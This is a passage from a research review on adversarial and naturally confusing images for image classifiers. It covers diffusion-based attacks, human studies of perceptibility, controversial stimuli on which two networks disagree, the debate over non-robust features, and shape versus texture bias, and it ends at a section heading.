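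| NatADiff, similar B | 99.3% | 64.3% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

AdvDiff's results with a random B largely fit the perturbation account. Either treatment cuts its success rate on ResNet-50 from nearly 100% to about 35%, close to its rate on networks not used to make the images. About 64 percentage points of its success therefore came from a fragile pattern aimed at ResNet-50.

NatADiff's images are sturdier, but they also contain a perturbation. With a random B, DiffPure removed about 40 points of their success on ResNet-50 and left the average for the other eight networks at 52%, almost exactly where it had been. Whatever misled the other networks was not a faint pattern. (DiffPure damages pictures too, which is probably why photographs with their perturbation removed still caused 22% errors.)

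The 31% in the AdvDiff row is harder to explain. Those images look almost the same as unsteered ones, and perturbations made against ResNet-50 hardly transfer to the other networks, raising their error rate on photographs only from 5.7% to 7.3%. Most likely, these networks misclassify nearly a third of the images Stable Diffusion generates from a class name alone, with or without steering. A small test of different steering strengths is consistent with this, since 50 images made with the weakest steering misled the other eight networks 33% of the time.

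The generator probably caused some of those errors. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the prompt "crane" could mean either. A generator may also draw the wrong species of lizard. In such cases the network may have correctly identified an image that doesn't show the requested class. Unsteered images from the same generator would have been a fairer baseline than photographs. If that baseline is about 31%, NatADiff's steering adds about 20 points with a random B and 33 with a similar one.

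The higher figure comes from the version that chooses a similar class, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge can lead to subtle mistakes, such as one breed of dog for another. For classes that people easily tell apart, the random version is the relevant one, and it misled the other networks about half the time. The order was the same in a smaller test on breeds of cats and dogs, where two networks other than the surrogate misclassified 6% of photographs, 18% of images from AdvDiff's method with a random B, 29% of images from NatADiff's with a random B, and 37% of images from NatADiff's with a similar B.

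### When a success is a failure of the generator

An image that really shows a banana also counts as a success if the request was for a burger. Collins and colleagues found that this happens when the joint prompt has too much weight. As they raised this weight, μ, from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, but some of the pictures at the higher settings contained both objects, and in others B had completely replaced A. They chose 0.2 partly because they found neither problem when they looked through the results at that value.

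The joint prompt contributes little at that setting. The random version averaged 56.8% with the prompt and 52.1% without it (μ = 0). AdvDiff's method averaged 39.0%, so most of NatADiff's advantage comes from its other changes, such as averaging the gradient and starting the push earlier.

When the surrogate was ViT-H, the largest network in the comparison, the random version had an average success rate of 73.2%, the highest in the main results. Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible artefacts, which they say artificially raised the success rate in this setting but not in the others. ViT-H separates unrelated classes well, so the program had to steer the images more forcefully, which damaged them.

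In an appendix, they report showing 22 people 60 randomly chosen images made against ResNet-50, some with a random B and some with a similar one. People saw the requested class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. If 9% of all the images failed to show the requested class, and all of those had been counted as successes, the corrected transfer rate would still be about 55%, down from 64.3%.

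However, the 9% may not apply to all the images. Collins and colleagues studied only 148 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because they are easy to recognise. This suits untrained judges, but it probably leaves out many classes that a generator draws wrongly. The question also named the two classes in advance, which makes both easier to see.

The three reported answers also do not include "both". A person who sees a burger with a banana beside it would probably report the requested class, and the image would count as a genuine error even though "banana" fairly describes part of it. This matters more for NatADiff than for most attacks, because the method deliberately adds features of B. A network that answers "banana" because of a yellow stripe has made a real mistake, unlike one that responds to an actual banana. Judges would have to report separately whether A is present and whether B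 is present to distinguish these cases.

Even if people reliably see A, these results do not establish a confusing distribution, because the success rate counts any wrong answer as a success. The eight other networks' errors may be spread over many classes.

### Edited photographs that people notice

Fazlija and colleagues collected far more human judgements, but for attacks that edit existing photographs. In their SCOOTER study, 346 people who had passed a colour vision test each rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which classified all 2,966 original photographs correctly.

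| Attack | What it changes | Misled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours of regions, through a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colours of regions, drawn from a realistic range | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | The image's code inside a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
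| AdvPP | The image, resampled near the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | The image's code, with freer changes | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An ordinary significance test would have been too lenient, because it can miss a real difference when there are too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues instead assumed that the ratings of altered and original images differ by more than 0.2 points, and tested whether they could reject that assumption. They could not reject it for any of the six attacks. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted margin.

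Newer attacks did not always produce images that looked more real to people. Images from SemAdv, a colour shift that Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018, looked more real than those from four of the other five attacks. AdvPP's images looked the most real but misled the network least, and NCF's did the reverse. People were also less sure of genuine photographs when they saw them among AdvPP's images, and the photographs' average rating fell to 0.59.

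The results might be less severe for a network without adversarial training, such as a standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes, so the attacks may have needed cruder edits. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason the recoloured images looked worse than the samples published with the original attacks.

The ratings do not measure whether people still see the original class. Someone can be certain that a photograph has been tampered with and equally certain that it shows a lizard, while a flawless picture of a different animal would earn a high rating. This matters most for ACA, which according to Fazlija and colleagues in effect produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. In the comparison by Collins and colleagues, ACA's images misled the eight networks other than the surrogate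 50% of the time. Without human labels, we cannot know how many of those images no longer showed the original object.

### Why automatic measures cannot replace the judges

A study like SCOOTER costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, with much the same instructions as their participants, at about $4.90 for a full set of images. It flagged most of the altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

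Researchers more often use the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of the features that a network computes from them. A low distance means that the two collections have similar features on average and a similar spread. By this measure, NCF's images were by far the closest to real photographs and AdvPP's were the furthest, although people had ranked the two in the opposite order.

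Part of that reversal may come from the number of images. Fazlija and colleagues could score only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for NCF and 240 for AdvPP, and small collections tend to give larger distances. Collins and colleagues reported that, with the same settings, NatADiff's distance from ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 66.5 for 2,000 images to 201 for 150 and 242 for 50.

Collins and colleagues use this measure to argue that their images resemble natural errors more closely than AdvDiff's do. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a random B, NatADiff's distance from ImageNet-A was 77.3, against 92.4 for AdvDiff's. But the version with a similar B, which transfers best, had a distance of 95.9, slightly worse than the 94.7 for the unaltered photographs in their comparison. DiffAttack, which only edits photographs, scored 76.8. AdvDiff's generated images were also closer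 by this measure to ordinary ImageNet photographs (48.9) than the real photographs were (58.0), so it can't be measuring realism alone.

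## Images on which two networks disagree, judged by people

Attacks like NatADiff rely on the class requested from the generator as the correct label. Optimising one image so that two networks confidently give it different classes removes that reliance, because at least one network must then disagree with the human label, whatever it is. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced the term "controversial stimulus" for such an image in *Controversial stimuli*.

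Searching for an image on which two networks disagree requires neither a label nor an assumption about how far an image can change before its class changes. People judge the image only after the search is finished. They may agree with either network, or see neither class, in which case both networks are wrong. Kriegeskorte told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, that his group usually finds that all the current models are wrong.

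The method misses any error that both networks share, because an image of A that both classify as B causes no disagreement. For example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *I Am Going MAD* that VGG16 and ResNet-34 gave the same wrong class to 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A (42%). The argument also assumes that each image has only one correct class, which is often false for photographs.

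### Disagreements over ordinary photographs

Wang and colleagues ran eleven ImageNet networks on 168,000 photographs from Flickr to find images on which the networks disagreed, using the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A. For each of the 55 pairs of networks, they kept 30 photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart in meaning and both networks gave their answer a probability of at least 80%. Five graduate students then judged whether each photograph contained the first network's class and whether it contained the second's.

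Exactly one network was right on 53.5% of the 1,650 photographs. Both were right on 32.9%, for example when a picture showed guacamole in a mortar, and neither was right on 13.6%. At least one network was therefore confidently wrong on about two thirds of these unaltered photographs. They were the most extreme disagreements in a large collection, so that share doesn't measure how often networks fail in general. Judges need to be able to answer "both" or "neither", because a forced choice between the two classes would have wrongly favored one network on nearly half of the photographs.

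### The first controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues generated their images instead of searching for them. They let each network give every class a separate probability, so that it could detect several classes in an image or none. For two networks f and g and two classes A and B, the score of an image x is

c(x) = min{ f(A | x), 1 − f(B | x), g(B | x), 1 − g(A | x) }

The score is close to 1 only if f detects A but not B, and g detects B but not A. The program starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75. Anything recognisable in the finished image must come from the networks, because the noise contained no picture.

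Two standard networks trained on MNIST digits usually produced an image in which people could see no digit. These are fooling images that the two networks classify as different digits. Letters, scrambled digits and scraps of photographs made up four fifths of one network's training images, but it still detected digits in images that people could not read.

The results were different when one of the two networks was generative. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, whereas a standard one learns only to tell the classes apart. The generative classifier that did best on digits has a separate model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. When Golan and colleagues made images on which it and a standard network disagreed, people could almost always read a digit in them, and it was the one the generative network had detected.

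Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Another 60 people did the same for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. The table gives the average correlation between a network's probabilities and a single person's ratings, taken from the tables Golan and colleagues published with the study.

| Network | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
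|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Digits, adversarial training under ℓ∞ | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Digits, adversarial training under ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Digits, generative | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training under ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, partly generative | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On digits, the networks' ranking for controversial images is almost the reverse of their ranking for ordinary ones. The network that did best on ordinary images was the least like people on controversial images. None of the networks predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did.

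The CIFAR-10 instructions probably affected the ratings. In pilot runs, some people rated every class zero for any image that did not look natural. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class, asked them to rate any such class at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for spotting objects that were hard to recognise. A person who gave a class a positive rating might therefore not have named it unprompted.

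Published descriptions of unrecognisable images mostly concern pairs of standard networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper, Golan and colleagues (2026) report that pairs of adversarially trained networks often produced them too. Such an image exposes a fault in both networks, but people give it no label that either network could contradict. To find out where people and networks draw the line between two classes, the team needed images that people could recognise.

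### Searching a generator without gradients

Reznik and colleagues took their images from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network trained on ImageNet. Its input is a vector of 128 random numbers and a set of class weights, which normally gives one class a weight of 1. They split the weight between A and B, equally at first, so the search started from hybrids of the two classes. They also limited the norm of the random vector to about what was typical in BigGAN's training, because extreme inputs might produce nonsense.

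The program looks for the input that gives an image x with the lowest value of

L = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

Each term is near zero when its network gives the assigned class a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. L is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 2.31 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1. L is therefore low only when both networks give their assigned classes a high probability.

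Reznik and colleagues lowered L with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs only the networks' probabilities. It represents promising inputs as a cloud with a centre and a spread. In each round it draws 22 inputs from the cloud, generates an image from each and calculates L. It then moves the cloud towards the inputs with the lowest values and stretches it in the directions that have lowered L. This continues for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images, and the finished picture is generated from the centre of the final cloud. A gradient search can fail only because a network's gradients are uninformative, which makes the network look more robust than it is. CMA-ES avoids that problem, and it also works on networks available only over the internet, as long as they return probabilities.

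Reznik and colleagues tested four networks, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ε of 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The four networks form six pairs. The researchers chose eight classes that are easy to tell apart, four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). There are 56 ways to assign one of these classes to the first network in a pair and a different one to the second.

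For each pair of networks and each assignment, they ran the search eight times and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Disagreements were easy to find. The planned runs produced 991 of the images, and a few extra runs produced the other 17.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgments. They saw the two assigned classes as labels, without knowing where the labels came from, and had no time limit. For each choice, they also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

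### Why the four networks average 50%

The first two columns of figures below give each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its robust accuracy, the share of photographs it still classified correctly under a standard set of attacks at an ε of 4/255. The last column gives the share of people's choices that matched the network's on the images made to target it.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Matched people |
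|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the last column looks like a dramatic failure. Much of it follows from the design. On every image one network prefers A, the other prefers B, and the person must choose A or B. Exactly one of the two networks therefore matches each choice. If m_f and m_g are the shares of choices that match the two networks in a pair, then

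m_f + m_g = 100%

Each network belongs to three pairs, which together include 504 images and 5,040 human choices. Across the four networks, this gives 20,160 comparisons with people. Each of the 10,080 human choices matches exactly one of the two networks in a pair, so the average agreement is 10,080/20,160, or 50%. The four figures in the table therefore average 50.0%, and would do so however the participants chose.

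The same arithmetic applies to subsets of the data. Reznik and colleagues report that the networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% on images that all ten people labelled alike, ranging from 45.3% to 54.5% across the four networks. When people were certain of their answer, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. Closer agreement among people could have spread the four networks further apart but could not have raised their average.

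### What the design left open

People mostly agreed about these images. The majority choice of the other nine judges predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's images they were judging. This rose to about 93% for choices that people marked as certain. By contrast, when Wei and colleagues minimised nearly the same loss with a diffusion model that draws digits, their participants gave varying answers to more than half of the images.

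One network could also have matched people's choices better than the others did. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's outputs, with enough randomness that they disagreed with each other as often as the real participants did. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, even on images made to target it. The pairing rule would have limited the other three to an average of about 38%. The generative network in the digit experiment had a similar advantage over the standard networks.

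No such winner appeared among the four robust networks. The most uneven split within a pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the six pairs tested. Each network's overall figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so one network could still have a slight advantage, but not one large enough to bring it close to the level of agreement between people. The network with the highest robust accuracy did no better than the one with the lowest.

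The binary score ignores how strongly a network prefers its class. A second measure gives more weight to images on which the person was confident or the network's preference was strong. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both reliably above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not. The strength of the convolutional networks' preferences seems weakly related to human judgment, even where their choices match people's no better than chance.

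### Networks that took no part in the search

The pairing rule does not limit how often a network can agree with people on images it was not used to make. Reznik and colleagues first tested each of the four networks on images made with pairs of the other three, and agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the failure on targeted images was therefore specific to the targeted network.

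They then tested 17 more adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking, excluding close relatives of the original four. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is stronger evidence than the 50% figures, because each of the 17 networks could have agreed with people on every image where people agreed with each other.

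The 17 networks agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the images, about as often as they agreed with people. They would have agreed with one another far more often if they had all made the same mistakes in recognizing lions. Each network therefore seems to differ from people largely in its own way.

Among the 17 networks, agreement did not increase with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size. With so few networks, however, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

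The experiment also lacks a baseline. BigGAN's hybrids may confuse networks even without a search for disagreement. Testing images with the same mixtures of classes but random inputs would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from the search and how much from the generator. For classes as different as a lion and a container ship, the gap on ordinary photographs would presumably be close to zero.

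### What a choice between two labels can hide

People can agree on a forced choice without recognising the object. An image may look to everyone like a smear with some fur in it, and they will all still prefer "lion" to "container ship". As with the fooling images, how much people seem to agree with a label depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The confidence buttons help, but a person can be certain that "lion" is the better label without being willing to call the picture a lion.

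People could not answer "both" or "neither", although the search started from mixtures of A and B. If a picture contains a recognisable truck and a recognisable frog, neither network is wrong, as in the third of Wang and colleagues' photographs on which both networks were right. If people see neither object, both networks are wrong, but one of them is still counted as matching people's answer. The two yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues used would have separated these cases.

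The networks' choices were also binary. For each image, Reznik and colleagues compared a network's scores for A and B and ignored the other 998 classes. An image qualified if each target network scored its own class above the other's, even if it gave a third class a higher probability. The search makes this less likely, since L uses probabilities over all 1,000 classes, but the selection condition does not rule it out. Nothing made it less likely for the other 17 networks. A network that classified a picture of a lion as a manhole cover would still count as matching people if it ranked "lion" above "container ship".

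The pictures also need not look natural. Reznik and colleagues describe object-like forms in all of them, some easy to recognise and others ambiguous. Song and colleagues count only realistic images as unrestricted adversarial examples, so an unknown share of the 1,008 pictures would not qualify. The eight classes are very different from one another, which rules out disputes over similar classes such as dog breeds, but they form only 28 of the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet classes. All the networks were also trained against the same kind of perturbation, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of robust network.

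### From disagreements to a confusing distribution

The images made for one pair of networks and one assignment of classes would form a confusing distribution only after being sorted by human label. Network g prefers B on all of them, but people do not reliably see A. Over the whole experiment, people chose each network's preferred class about equally often. After sorting, g prefers B on every image that people consistently label A, and f prefers A on every image that they label B.

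Sorting in this way gives only the weak version of a confusing distribution. The search ran both networks on thousands of images to find each one, so the results do not show how often either network would fail on random BigGAN images. The sorting also needs a second group of judges. If all ten judges see A in an image, then at 95% confidence at least 74% of people would see A, and even that bound is optimistic for an image chosen because its answers were unanimous.

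The stronger claim, that many networks share the failure, would require their agreement with people to be close to zero, because a network that reliably assigns B to pictures of A almost never matches the human choice. The 17 additional networks matched it about two thirds of the time, which is closer to human judgment than to a shared failure. Reznik and colleagues did not retrain any network on their images, so their results do not show whether a few thousand correctly labelled examples would remove the errors.

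## Image features that networks use and people do not

When a network and a person assign an image different classes, they must be relying on different properties of it. The network may be using patterns too faint for people to see, or people may rely more on the outline than the network does. Researchers have proposed several such explanations. Some predict errors on unaltered photographs, while others apply only to perturbed ones.

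### Faint patterns that predict the class

Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the class, including patterns people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some of these patterns are reliable on ordinary images but so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

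E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is also robust if the match survives when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that is useful but not robust helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and picked a target class for each training image. They then used projected gradient descent to perturb the image towards that class, keeping the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to at most 0.5. A perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. They replaced the image's label with the target class, so a picture perturbed towards "frog" that still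 looked like a dog was labelled "frog".

They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
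| Perturbed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed rule gives better evidence despite its lower score, because it labeled every image as the next class in the list. Every dog in the training set therefore had the label "frog". A network that had learned from the visible animals would have classified the test dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations what distinguishes real frogs from real dogs.

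A companion experiment tried to remove the faint patterns instead. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values as x in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. They gave the resulting picture x's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack with perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most 0.25, it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. When they built the pictures with a standard network, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The training images therefore affect how vulnerable a network is, even when the training procedure stays the same.

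The same idea could explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, since separately trained networks would pick up the same faint patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial images made for ResNet-50 most often misled the designs that had learned most from this training.

### What the critics found

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got the same result. The disagreement was over how to interpret that result.

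Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a perturbation can carry a faint trace of a visible feature. Random relabelling breaks any link between, say, a blue background and the label "aeroplane". But perturbing images towards "aeroplane" might make them all very slightly bluer, and a network could learn from that to associate blue backgrounds with aeroplanes. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. It classified 23.5% of the test images correctly after training on the randomly relabelled set, and 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10. Visible features therefore explain part of the random result and apparently none of the fixed-rule result.

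Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a flaw in the definition. For a linear feature with weights a, whose value before scaling has a standard deviation of σ across the data, the correlation with the label under an ℓ2 attack is

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε·‖a‖ / σ

Combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a mixture that is useful on ordinary images but whose correlation with the correct label turns negative under perturbation. The mixture then counts as a useful non-robust feature, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such mixtures could not have produced their result. The perturbation would flip only the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the images relabelled by a fixed rule would fail on ordinary ones.

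Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing a new network can use. He looked for an image x close to the original that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Here f is the target network, t is the wrong class, y is the correct class, and the f_i are ten other networks trained for the same task. The perturbation has to make f predict t while the other ten networks still predict y. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images.

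| Perturbations | New network gives the same wrong class | After training on the relabelled images: true class | After training on the relabelled images: next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, standard attack | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, standard attack | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran's attack | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how a network trained on the relabelled images classifies ordinary test photographs. A network that learns from the visible object labels each photograph as the next class in the list. Networks trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost entirely from the visible object.

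Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no faint patterns to find. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 at every pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost any test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

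In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They welcomed Nakkiran's result as further evidence that the perturbations that transfer are the ones that carry useful features. They also wrote that networks trained on their fixed-rule images rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects. Nakkiran's replication supports this for ℓ2 perturbations (33.2% to 27.3%) but not for ℓ∞, where networks relied more on the visible objects. It seems well established that useful faint patterns exist, but how much networks rely on them depends on the attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both samples that use such features and samples that do not directly use them, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

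### Mislabelled photographs with no perturbation

Wallace (2019) obtained a similar result without perturbing the images in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training data, and it then classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, kept the 18,768 it misclassified, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these wrongly labelled photographs classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

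Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on what the original network learned, and that this can happen even when the images are unrelated to the task. He used a network that reads digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on those labels then classified 91.0% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that knowledge passes from one network to the other, but say that this knowledge consists of features. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". Another network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with "frog", which helps it classify real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's perturbed images also had labels that matched the original network's answers, yet taught a new network almost nothing about the real classes. Matching labels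 are therefore not enough by themselves to pass on this knowledge.

Wallace collected 18,768 unaltered photographs that a network labels differently from people. He chose them by checking the network's labels, so they answer only the weak version of the question. But the mistakes cannot be random, because another network learned the classes from these wrong labels, which it could not have done from random ones. Something in each picture tends to go with the class the network wrongly assigned. A better-trained network makes fewer mistakes, and those might carry less information.

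### Confusing distributions made from faint patterns

The relabelled images come close to a confusing distribution that several networks share. With the standard ℓ2 attack, a separately trained network assigned the intended wrong class to 82.5% of Nakkiran's images, so the networks usually agreed on the wrong class. They do not agree in this way on ImageNet-A. However, Nakkiran's bound of 2.5 amounts to about 11 brightness levels per value, which people would probably notice, and he did not ask anybody to label the images. Because the images are perturbed, they also do not show that ordinary photographs can have the same effect.

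Nakkiran's commentary also makes an argument about ordinary photographs. If someone trains a network on images perturbed by the fixed rule but keeps the original labels, each deer has a faint dog pattern and the label "deer", and each dog has a faint frog pattern and the label "dog". The training set looks correctly labeled to a person. But the network learns to associate the dog pattern with the label "deer", so it predicts "deer" for an unaltered photograph of a dog, which contains the same pattern.

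Estimating how often this happens requires no new experiment, because training treats class names as interchangeable. Renaming the classes turns the 43.7% accuracy reported by Ilyas and colleagues into a 43.7% rate of giving an unaltered photograph one particular wrong class. Only the training images are perturbed. That rate is still far too low for a confusing distribution, but the argument shows that agreement between people and a network on the whole training set does not guarantee agreement on new photographs.

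### Texture, colour and broken outlines

People can also see many of the cues that mislead networks, and simply give them less weight. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, with what they called cue-conflict images. A program took the layout of one picture and repainted it with the surface pattern of another, producing for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then chose among 16 classes. The usual summary of the results, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, is

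shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the surface. For people, Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9%. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 it was 22.1%.

Unlike ImageNet-A images, images that combine one class's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, have a wrong class chosen in advance. Making them also requires no answers from the classifier under test. But shape bias counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture. A network that gives the shape for 8 images in 100, the texture for 2 and something else for 90 has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gives the shape for 80 and the texture for 20. A strong texture bias therefore doesn't mean that a network calls nearly every cat with elephant skin an elephant.

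*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the surface pattern includes recognisable outlines from the picture that supplied the texture. A network that gives the "texture" class for such an image may be responding to a shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weaken shape, texture or colour separately, instead of making them compete, and compare how people and networks perform. They find that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance substantially. This may be compatible with the finding that networks favour texture when cues conflict. Giving a picture of a cat an elephant's skin keeps the cat's outline but destroys small shapes such as its eyes and whiskers. A network that depends on those small shapes would no longer recognise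 the cat and might use the skin texture instead.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on cue-conflict versions of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. As in older work, standard networks relied mostly on texture, but networks whose training also used language relied markedly more on shape.

Colour can matter just as much to networks. Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, taught 65 people and three networks to tell seven kinds of primate apart, then tested them on new pictures, some with a strong red, green or blue tint. The typical person's accuracy was 86% on natural pictures and 81% on tinted ones, while ResNet-50's fell from 76% to 24%. Each condition had only 21 pictures, so ResNet-50 got five tinted pictures right, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Applying the tint requires no information from a network. In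 ImageNet-A, cropping away the background improved every network tested, which places the misleading cue outside the object.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced pictures of everyday objects to outlines, broke the outlines into short fragments and removed most of the fragments. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 12 classes. They were still right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments left. Most networks recognised the complete outlines nearly as well as people did, but barely beat guessing once the outlines were broken, even with a new final layer trained for the task. Larger models seem to have become more like people.

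Across 1,038 networks, training set size correlated with accuracy at 0.81, and network design mattered much less. A few networks trained on about five billion images approached human accuracy, and GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that networks they trained on broken outlines acquired a strong shape bias, which suggests that cue-conflict images partly measure the ability to join fragments.

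A network and a person can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues compared people's and networks' errors on images distorted by blur, noise, loss of contrast and other means in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026). They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, to compare errors on images that people found similarly hard. Vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors were as similar to people's as people's errors were to one another's.

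### Changes that networks ignore

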